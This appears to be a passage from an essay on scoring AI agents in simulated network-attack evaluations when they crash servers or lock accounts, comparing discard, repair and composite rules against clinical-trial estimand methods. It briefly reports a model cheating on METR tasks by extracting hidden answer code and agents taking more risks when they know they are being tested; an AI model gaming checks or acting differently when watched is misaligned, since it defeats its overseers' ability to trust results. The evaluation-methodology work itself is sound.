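AI models seem to show a similar gap. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the average success rate on simulated network attacks rose from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for GPT-6 Astra, while the rate on evasion tasks rose only from 51% to 52%. The attack scores were already close to the maximum, so this is limited evidence about how the two skills develop, but it shows that a model can be excellent at attacking and mediocre at evasion. Evading detection is also different from avoiding damage,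 since a stealthy exploit can still corrupt a database.

Some attackers want to cause damage. An attacker who only wants a company's database offline succeeds as soon as it crashes, and would find a careful agent less useful. A ransomware gang also wants disruption, but usually later. In the six-step range, a gang that plans to encrypt every machine needs the domain controller to keep running until the gang controls all logins, so an early crash would set the gang back as much as it would a spy.

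An agent may also be less careful in a test than it is able to be. If it knows it is attacking an isolated copy, it has good reason to take risks, because no one depends on the machines. It might be more careful on a company's network, or if the attacker told it to be. In that case, if the evaluator lets the damage stand, the result understates what the agent could achieve elsewhere. Evaluators could estimate this effect by running the same model on identical copies of a range and telling it in only half of the runs that the network is a test.

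### Agents and professionals on a live network

On a live network, damage affects real people. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, December 2025) describes a test on a large university's computer science network, which had about 8,000 hosts on 12 subnets. Most were Unix machines, with some Windows computers and embedded devices. Ten professionals, each paid $2,000, spent up to ten hours looking for vulnerabilities. The researchers ran their own agent, ARTEMIS, for 16 hours in each of two configurations and scored the first ten hours.

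The better configuration of ARTEMIS came second overall with nine valid vulnerabilities, while the top-ranked professional found 13. Three runs with simpler agent software produced four valid findings each. Two other agents refused the task, and another stalled while still exploring the network.

Lin and colleagues' definition of unsafe activity included anything that could cause an outage, lock an account or permanently destroy data. They observed none from people or agents, and they describe no near misses. This is mildly reassuring, because every professional began with network scans, which the researchers warn can degrade critical services. One professional used the scanner's fastest timing setting.

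However, only five agent runs produced findings. If none of the five caused damage, the 95% confidence interval for the true damage rate still runs from 0% to 52%. A brief crash on a forgotten device could also have gone unnoticed among 8,000 hosts.

The precautions make it harder to say what the agents would have done on their own. Their instructions were to identify disruptive exploits without triggering them, and to monitor the impact of high-volume techniques such as password guessing. A member of the research team, a computer science student with security experience and training from the university's IT department, watched each session in real time and could end the agent's program, shut down its machine or cut its network connection. Someone from the IT department also watched the network's logs and infrastructure for problems.

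The professionals also had to avoid destructive actions, but they could restart a machine or service if an exploit required it. If the machine or service didn't come back, they were to contact the university, so the rules allowed for some repair even on a live network.

The monitors reported no unsafe activity, so they presumably had little to stop. The study therefore suggests that agents can work without obvious damage when they are told to be careful and someone is watching. It can't show how an agent would behave without those instructions, or how often an unattended agent would cause an outage. ARTEMIS also used models that are now old, with GPT-5 in one configuration and a mixture including Claude Sonnet 4 in the other.

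The study can't show whether noisy behaviour would have got an agent caught. The IT staff knew about the test and manually approved flagged actions that the university's defences would normally have blocked, which they would not have done for a real intruder.

The scoring also gave participants little reason to avoid risky exploits. Each vulnerability earned points for how hard it was to find and how hard it was to exploit. A participant who confirmed a vulnerability without exploiting it received the detection points minus 20% of the exploit points. For a flaw worth two points for detection and eight for exploitation, a participant who exploited it would have earned 10 points, while one who confirmed it but stopped there out of caution would have earned 0.4, before the separate points for severity.

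The task was to find as many separate vulnerabilities as possible. If the agents crashed one host, they would still have had thousands of others to examine, so they rarely needed to keep a machine running for a later step.

Evaluators who want to remove the supervision could use a copy of a real system. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used several frontier models to look for misconfigurations in a staging version of AISI's own research platform, which they describe as a defended cloud environment. They found one that let attackers impersonate other users. On a separate copy like this, an evaluator could let an agent break things and see how the defences respond, without cutting off the real system's users.

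### What AISI says its ranges leave out

AISI is fairly open about how its ranges differ from real networks. Because the range "The Last Ones" has no defenders and no penalties for triggering alerts, AISI concluded in April 2026 that it couldn't say for sure whether Claude Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. A later AISI post describes the ranges as small, undefended company networks where the attacker already has initial access.

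These caveats are about detection, and a range can lack defenders whether or not it repairs damage. If AISI left every crashed service down, an agent would have more reason to be careful with its targets, but it could still make any amount of noise.

According to Help Net Security, the stronger security controls on Zero Energy included automated endpoint protection, which looks for malicious activity on each machine. But the range had no security operations team and no human or AI response to incidents, so no one would have investigated a crashed server.

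In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre also warns that the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team.

However, an attacker may be able to finish before the defenders respond instead of evading them. AISI, as Mathur quotes it, says that an attacker would need to "avoid or outpace" defenders. GPT-6.2 Astra's median Zero Energy run took 15.4 hours, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives a time of just over five hours, presumably for the fastest run. An agent this fast could finish before anyone responds if a company takes a day to look into a crashed server, but the same crash could end the attack if the company responds within an hour.

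The Jakarta Post also quotes AISI as calling its results "a floor, not a ceiling". The phrase refers to the models' capabilities, which AISI believes are greater than the test revealed. This is consistent with the caveats, because a model can be more capable than its score on an undefended range suggests and still fail against a company that actively defends its network.

### Bad luck and the highest reachable ability

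Repairing damage helps evaluators who want to know the most a model can do, because it keeps an unlucky crash from hiding the later steps. They can also make up for bad luck by running the test more times. In the earlier example with three fragile targets in a row, an agent got past all three in only 17% of runs if crashes were final, but it would have an 85% chance of doing so at least once in ten runs. If the evaluator only needs to know whether the model can do it at all, ten runs will usually be enough, and crashes can stay final. Repairs become more attractive when each run is expensive or success is very rare.

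Whether repairs overstate an agent's skill depends on which skill the evaluator wants to measure. Repairs raise the agent's measured chance of getting through a particular network if its services wouldn't recover by themselves. But they don't credit the agent with exploiting a flaw it can't exploit, unless repeated restarts make the attack possible, as in *Hacking Blind*.

### Which questions call for lasting damage

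An evaluator can choose between repairing damage and leaving it by starting from the question the test has to answer.

| What the evaluator wants to know | Should damage last? |
|---|---|
| Can the model exploit this flaw at all? | No. A fresh copy after each crash gives more evidence per run |
| Can it complete the later steps? | No. An early crash would keep it from reaching them |
| How likely is it to get through one particular company's network? | Yes, except for what that company would repair, and no faster than the company would repair it |
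| What does it cost to break into any one of many companies? | Yes, but after a failure the agent moves on to a new network |
| Would defenders notice the attack? | Yes, and the range also needs defenders |
| How careful is the model without instructions? | Not necessarily. The evaluator can count the damage and then repair it, as long as the agent doesn't learn to expect repairs |

Damage can also have a consequence without being permanent. The evaluator could restart a crashed service but end the run with some probability each time, to represent an administrator who investigates and finds the intruder. In the three-attempt example, a 50% chance of discovery after each crash gives the agent a 66% chance of success, roughly midway between its chances with and without restarts. The 50% is invented, and a realistic figure would have to come from companies' incident records or from ranges with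 good defenders. It would vary greatly between, for example, a hospital with two administrators and a bank with a night shift.

A government worried about ransomware gangs, which can often choose among many victims, would learn most from the cost of a successful intrusion across many networks. If it is worried about an attack on a particular power company, it needs test runs in which a broken service stays broken for as long as it would at that company.

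## How to score a damaged run

Suppose an evaluator runs two agents 20 times each on the six-step range and leaves all damage in place. Agent A completes 8 runs and stalls after four steps in the other 12. Agent B also completes 8 runs. In 6 others it stalls after four steps, and in the remaining 6 it crashes the database server after four steps and can't continue.

Each agent completed six steps in 8 of its 20 runs and four steps in the other 12, so the two are equal on the usual measures, with a 40% completion rate and an average of 4.8 steps per run. But several of the other ways to score the damaged runs put agent B ahead.

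| How the evaluator treats damage | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Counts a damaged run as a failure | 40% | 40% |
| Credits the steps before the damage | 4.8 steps | 4.8 steps |
| Discards damaged runs | 40% | 57% |
| Repairs the damage and lets the agent continue | 40% | 55% |
| Repairs it, but gives half credit for finishing afterwards | 40% | 47.5% |
| Counts disruption as a success | 40% | 70% |
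| Reports the damage rate separately | 0% | 30% |

Discarding the six crashed runs leaves agent B with 8 completions in 14 runs. If the evaluator instead restores the server in all six and the agent then finishes three of them, it has 11 completions in 20 runs, or 9.5 if those three get half credit. If a crashed database would satisfy the attacker, the 8 takeovers and 6 crashes make 14 successes in 20 runs.

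With 20 runs per agent, chance could explain much of the spread in completion rates. The 95% confidence interval is about 19% to 64% for 8 completed runs out of 20, and 29% to 82% for 8 out of 14. Chance is less likely to explain the difference in damage rates. If the agents were equally likely to cause damage, all six damaged runs would come from the same agent only about 2% of the time.

Even the simplest rule needs a precise definition of a damaged run. Suppose that in two of its eight completed runs, agent B locked the staff account, waited half an hour and then finished. If the evaluator fails only the runs that damage ended, agent B still scores 40%. If the evaluator fails every run with any damage, agent B scores 30%. Discarding those runs instead of failing them would leave 6 completions in 12 runs, or 50%.

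### Matching the rule to the question

Medical researchers have a similar problem when a patient stops taking the trial drug or needs a second one. ICH, the international body that harmonises the rules for testing medicines, covers such cases in its guideline E9(R1), *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019). The guideline defines an "intercurrent event" as anything that happens after treatment begins and affects what the measurements mean or whether they exist. It describes five strategies for handling these events, and each has an equivalent on a test network.

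| ICH strategy | Equivalent on a range | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy: use the final result whatever happened | Score what the agent achieved, with the damage left in place | How often does the agent finish if nobody repairs anything? |
| Composite variable: make the event part of the outcome | Count damage as a failure, or as a success if disruption is the goal | How often does it finish without damage, or cause the harm the attacker wants? |
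| While on treatment: use only what came before the event | Credit the steps before the damage | How far does it get before it breaks something? |
| Hypothetical: estimate the result without the event | Repair the damage and continue | How often would it finish if the server came back? |
| Principal stratum: study only patients who would, or would not, have the event | Compare agents only where neither would cause damage | Which agent is better when neither breaks anything? |

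The treatment-policy and composite strategies give the same completion rate when damage always ends the run, as it does in the original example. They differ when the agent causes a temporary lockout but still finishes. A government that wants to know whether an intrusion would succeed should count those runs as successes. A company choosing an agent to test its own network may prefer to count them as failures, because the lockout would have kept an employee from working.

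Crediting a run for the steps before the damage can make an agent that causes damage look like one that merely got stuck. Agents A and B both get four points for each unsuccessful run, although agent B may have found the flaw in the database server and agent A may not have. ICH recommends that researchers who use only the measurements before an event also report when that event occurred. On a range, this would mean listing the step and minute at which each server crashed.

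The hypothetical strategy depends on exactly what the evaluator imagines. "If the database server hadn't crashed" could mean that the server was sturdier, that the agent guessed the memory layout correctly or that it chose another exploit. These scenarios would lead to different completion rates. "If the server had restarted after ten minutes" is much clearer, and the evaluator can test it by repairing the server and letting the agent continue.

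Some hypothetical questions aren't worth answering. ICH considers it of limited interest how patients would have done if those who stopped taking a drug because of side effects had been able to continue, since being unable to tolerate a drug may itself show that it doesn't help them. In the same way, if every exploit an agent writes crashes the database server, its success rate on a server that can't crash is a poor measure of the danger to a company whose server can.

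Evaluators can treat different events differently. They might leave account lockouts in place, because the company they are imitating has the same lockout rule, but repair a server that crashes far more easily than the company's own. ICH allows researchers to mix approaches like this in clinical trials, provided they state their choices clearly.

### What discarding does to the result

When the agent causes the damage, discarding damaged runs removes almost only failures, because a damaged run only occasionally finishes. The completion rate therefore tends to rise as the agent does more damage. If agent B had crashed the server in all 12 of its unsuccessful runs, only its 8 completed runs would remain, and it would score 100% despite being the more destructive agent.

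Discarding the six crashed runs gives a good estimate of how the agent would do against a sturdier server only if those runs would otherwise have succeeded as often as the other 14 did, which was 57% of the time. They might have succeeded more often if the agent crashes the server mainly when it has found the right flaw and is close to getting in, or less often if it turns to risky exploits only after everything else has failed.

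An evaluator who can't repair the server can still give upper and lower limits for the completion rate. Agent B's rate is 40% if none of the six crashed runs would have finished and 70% if all of them would have. ICH suggests checking how far an assumption has to change before the conclusion changes. Here one run is enough, because the agents are equal only if none of the six would have finished.

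Discarding crashed runs also makes the comparison with agent A unfair. All of agent A's runs count, including those in which a riskier approach might have crashed the server, but agent B's runs count only if the server didn't crash. Comparing only the patients without side effects in two treatment groups would be the same mistake, because the two drugs may cause side effects in different people. ICH considers such a comparison very difficult to justify.

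Discarding damaged runs is easier to defend when the infrastructure fails for reasons unrelated to the agent. If a power failure stops six of an agent's 20 runs at random, the other 14 are still a fair sample. An agent with a true completion rate of 40% would complete 5.6 of them on average, which is still 40%. The smaller sample makes the estimate less precise, but it doesn't favor any agent.

In long evaluations, discarding damaged runs can bias the result even when the faults are unrelated to the agent's actions. Suppose an agent completes 40% of its runs, successful runs take 15 hours and unsuccessful ones 40, and a fault occurs on average once every 100 hours. About 86% of the successful runs avoid a fault (e^−0.15), compared with 67% of the unsuccessful ones (e^−0.4). Discarding the runs with faults would therefore raise the measured completion rate from 40% to 46%.

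Rerunning the lost runs from the start doesn't remove this bias, because faults will also interrupt the longer reruns more often. The evaluator can instead resume each run from a snapshot taken before the fault, if the snapshot includes the agent's record as well as the machines.

Sometimes the evaluator can't determine what caused a crash. Suppose agent B clearly caused four of its six crashes, but the cause of the other two is unknown. If the agent caused those two, they count as failures, and it completed 8 of 20 runs, or 40%. If the infrastructure caused them, the evaluator can exclude them, and the agent completed 8 of 18, or 44%. Reporting both figures is more honest than assigning the two runs to whichever cause seems more likely.

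### Exclusions in published tests

Evaluators have made similar choices about runs that ended when the model refused to continue. In the network-attack tests in *AgentCyberRange*, Claude Opus 4.7 stopped 12 trials for safety reasons. The paper excludes these trials and reports an average success rate of 15% for the rest, compared with 32% for GPT-5.5.

A refusal comes from the model, unlike a power failure. Excluding refusals makes sense when measuring what Opus 4.7 can do if it doesn't refuse, but it overstates what an attacker would get from the model as tested. If each trial was one of three attempts at one of the eight ranges, there were 24 trials, and counting the refusals as failures could roughly halve the 15%.

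The choice of rule mattered even more in June 2026, when METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes in half of its attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

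| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. METR normally counts cheating as failure but didn't consider any of the three values a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating runs was especially unhelpful because it left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Similarly, if an agent on a range crashed the database server every time it reached step 5, discarding those runs would remove all the evidence about that step.

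Unlike cheating, which helps a model reach its score, damage usually stops an agent from improving its score. But in both cases the model's own behaviour determines which runs the scoring rule affects. More accurate timing or more computing power would not have settled which of METR's three values to use.

### Making damage part of the score

Some contests combine progress and damage in a single score. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, organised by the US military research agency DARPA, fully automated systems had to repair vulnerable programs and attack their rivals' programs. In *House Rules*, Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018) explain that the scoring they designed had to measure availability, meaning whether a repaired program still worked, because a program that does nothing is perfectly secure.

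In the final, each system received a score for every program in every round:

score = availability × security × evaluation

Availability ran from 0 to 1. Security was 2 if no rival had successfully attacked the program and 1 otherwise. Evaluation ran from 1 to 2, depending on how many rivals the system had successfully attacked. The round's score was the product of the three, so a perfect round was worth 4 points and a program that was down scored zero, however good the system's attacks were.

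The organisers measured availability by testing whether a program still gave correct answers and how much time and memory it used. DARPA's *Scoring a Challenge Binary Set* describes comparing each repaired program with a reference version, so that teams didn't lose points for slowness that was already in the original. Evaluators who score availability on a range need a similar baseline, such as a copy of the range without an agent.

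Agents A and B both average 4.8 steps, but agent A would rank higher if the evaluator multiplied the steps in each run by availability, the share of the range's four servers still working at the end. Agent B's six crashed runs would then be worth three points each (4 × ¾), which would lower its average to 4.5. If a single broken server reduced a run's score to zero, agent B's average would fall to 3.6. Agent A would stay at 4.8 either way. These scores would suit a company that wants to test its own network without disrupting it, but a government that relied on them could badly underestimate a dangerous agent.

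The Cyber Grand Challenge also penalized repairs. A team that replaced a program scored zero for it in that round, which roughly represented the downtime a company would suffer. Suppose rivals were successfully attacking a program every round, and the team had no successful attacks of its own. Leaving the program alone earned 1 point per round. A perfect replacement earned 0 in the first round and 2 in each round after that, so the two totals were equal after two rounds and replacement was ahead from the third.

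A penalty like this makes sense because it reflects lost time. Giving half credit for a repaired run, as in the first table, has no such basis. It lowers agent B's result from 55% to 47.5%, a figure with no clear meaning. It would be better to make the agent wait as long as the company would take to restore the server, and deduct the wait from its remaining time.

#### How competitors responded

Contestants adapt to scoring rules. Slow programs lost points in the Cyber Grand Challenge, so one team slowed its rivals' services by attacking them with code that ran in an endless loop. The same rule discouraged most teams from filtering network traffic, because filtering added delay. Price and colleagues learned from interviews that some teams had been unsure how many points they would lose for that delay.

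*Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019), a survey of ways to score cyber defence, cites the contest as an example of how reducing security to one number can encourage bad practices. Likewise, an AI agent that knows it will lose points for every crash may avoid the exploit in step 5, and an evaluator could mistake its caution for a lack of skill.

#### A test with AI attackers and defenders

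*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) shows how much an availability requirement can change a conclusion. The researchers ran 23 15-minute matches between teams of AI agents on Hack The Box, a security-training platform, and obtained results for 46 teams. Each team used one Claude Sonnet 4 agent to defend a machine and another to attack an identical one.

| What counts as success | Share of teams |
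|---|---|
| Attack: the agent gets into the rival's machine | 28.3% |
| Defence: the agent repairs at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Defence: it also keeps its services fully available | 23.9% |
| Defence: it also keeps the rival out | 15.2% |

Without an availability requirement, the defenders succeeded significantly more often than the attackers. With the requirement, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Of the 25 teams that repaired a flaw, only 11 did so with full availability, so more than half of the successful repairs failed the stricter test. A defender that broke a service failed this test even if it later fixed the service.

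However, Balassone and colleagues made the rule stricter only for the defenders. An attacker that got in counted as successful whatever happened to the rival's services, although the instructions prohibited deliberately making services unavailable. The fall from 54.3% to 23.9% is strong evidence that these defenders often disrupted their own machines. It is much weaker evidence about whether AI is better at attack or defence, especially since the model dates from 2025.

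The platform's own scoring system shows how arbitrary the weighting of progress against damage can be. A team could earn 100 points for capturing a user's secret file, another 200 for the administrator's, and up to 200 for keeping its services running. In one match, a team captured a user's file but lost 100 availability points, so it drew with a team that had captured nothing. In another, a team captured both files and won 350 to 100, despite keeping only 50 of its availability points.

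Captured files decided only 3 of the 11 matches that had a winner, so differences in availability must have decided the other 8. A reader who saw only the final scores could easily mistake a team that left its machine alone for a skilled attacker.

### When a crash counts as a success

The Cyber Grand Challenge used two definitions of a successful attack. In the qualifying event, where the systems had 24 hours to examine 131 programs, an input that crashed a program with a memory fault or an illegal instruction was enough to prove a flaw. In the final, the attacker had to either crash the program while controlling two particular values inside the processor or read four bytes from a protected area of memory.

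The qualifying rule suits a test of whether an agent can find a flaw, while the final's rule comes closer to testing whether it can take over the machine. At step 5, agent B might get credit for its six crashes under the qualifying rule, but under the final's rule it would get credit only if it had controlled what happened. Neither rule measures how much a crash would harm a company.

Agent B's 70% therefore means only that it either took over the network or crashed the database server in 14 of 20 runs. This doesn't show that agent B is better at sabotage than agent A. The evaluator asked both agents to take over the domain controller, and agent A might have crashed the server every time if that had been the goal. To compare their ability to disrupt a network, the evaluator should run a separate test with that objective.

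The 70% also doesn't fully measure harm. If agent A had crashed the web server after copying the staff password, the company would have lost its website, even though no later step of the attack needed the server. To estimate harm, an evaluator has to record every outage, including those that don't affect the attack, and how long the company would take to recover.

Other tests treat disruption as a violation of the rules. One set of instructions in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) tells agents not to carry out denial-of-service attacks, destroy system files or guess passwords by brute force. Evaluators who set such a rule have to decide whether an accidental crash breaks it. Either way, they shouldn't count the crash as a success for an agent that was trying to obey.

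### Why the damage rate needs its own line

In *StealthBench*, Dawson and Wood (2026) set out to measure whether agents attack discreetly as well as successfully. They gave eight models five attempts at each of 14 tasks, for a total of 560 runs. One of their six categories of misconduct is destructive operations, such as deleting a company's data to prove that the agent has administrator access. The other categories include leaking passwords and setting off alarms.

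Three language models reviewed each run and decided by majority vote whether the agent had behaved acceptably. The safe success rate is the share of runs in which the agent solved the task and passed the review. The reckless solve rate is the share in which it solved the task but failed the review. The two rates add up to the ordinary success rate. No tested model had a safe success rate above 54%.

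These two rates are useful when an agent can do damage and still succeed, but they can't distinguish agent A from agent B. Both agents would have a safe success rate of 40% and a reckless solve rate of 0%, assuming the reviewers found nothing wrong with the completed runs. Agent B's six crashes happened in runs it didn't complete, so neither rate includes them. On a range, such crashes are often the most important cases. The reviewers also judge unsuccessful runs, so an evaluator could report how often those contained destructive operations.

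A reckless solve isn't necessarily a damaged run either, because an agent can fail the review for leaking a password without breaking anything.

Dawson and Wood exclude runs in which the test software crashed or the network timed out, but count runs that reached the step limit as failures. This is sensible for small tasks in separate containers. On a large range, a network timeout may mean that the agent has overloaded a server, in which case excluding the run would hide the damage.

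Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes a scoring system for longer attacks but gives no rule for scoring damaged runs. The company's experts rate the difficulty of each step before any AI system attempts it. They consider six skills, including exploit development and operational security, which covers evading defences and working with discipline. Avoiding damage would fit best under operational security, but the article doesn't mention it.

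SOLVE+ could still make step counts more informative by rating the difficulty of each step. In Irregular's example, an attack modelled on the Russian group APT29, moving to another machine rates 3.4 and collecting data there rates 0.8. An agent that causes damage just before the move has therefore missed a much harder step than one that causes damage just before collecting the data, although a plain count would deduct one step for either. In an earlier notice, Irregular warns that a single score may be misleading and recommends looking at each skill separately.

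### A reporting form

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by choosing the main scoring rule before the first run and publishing enough detail for readers to apply a different one. Similarly, ICH expects clinical researchers to define their main question in advance, state which analyses they planned and which they added later, and report the number and timing of intercurrent events in each group.

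This form does the same for the two agents. It assumes that the evaluator copied the range and the agent's record at each crash, and used the copies for the repaired runs after the original runs ended.

| Item | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Main rule, fixed before the first run | Damage stands | Damage stands |
| Instructions about avoiding damage | None | None |
| Runs started and scored | 20 and 20 | 20 and 20 |
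| Completed without damage | 8 | 8 |
| Completed despite damage | 0 | 0 |
| Stalled on an undamaged range | 12 | 6 |
| Stopped by agent-caused damage | 0 | 6, all at step 5 |
| Stopped by an infrastructure fault | 0 | 0 |
| Stopped for an unknown reason | 0 | 0 |
| Completion rate under the main rule | 40% (19% to 64%) | 40% (19% to 64%) |
| Completion rate with repairs | 40% (19% to 64%) | 55% (32% to 77%) |
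| Damage rate | 0% (0% to 17%) | 30% (12% to 54%) |
| Interventions during scored runs | None | None |
| Interventions on copies | None | Six database server repairs |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. Readers who prefer another scoring rule can calculate the result from the published counts, without the logs. For instance, someone concerned about sabotage can add the six crashes to agent B's eight completions.

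The two completion rates will usually be more informative if one is measured with damage left in place and the other with repairs. Counting damage as failure and crediting the steps before it both give the agents equal scores, so reporting only those two rates would hide the difference between the agents. If the evaluator can't make the repairs, the limits of 40% and 70% can replace the rate with repairs.

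The form should include any instructions about damage, because they may change how often it happens. METR suspects that the wording of its instructions affected how often GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, and wording probably affects how often crashes and lockouts happen too. The list of interventions should include both automatic restarts and manual repairs, with the time each one took.

Unexpected damage may force an evaluator to change the scoring rule after testing has begun. Suppose the rule covers only crashed servers and locked accounts, and in its seventh run an agent fills the physical disk that the whole range runs on. The evaluator should then write a rule for full disks, apply it to both agents' runs, including the first six, and publish the results under both the old and new rules.
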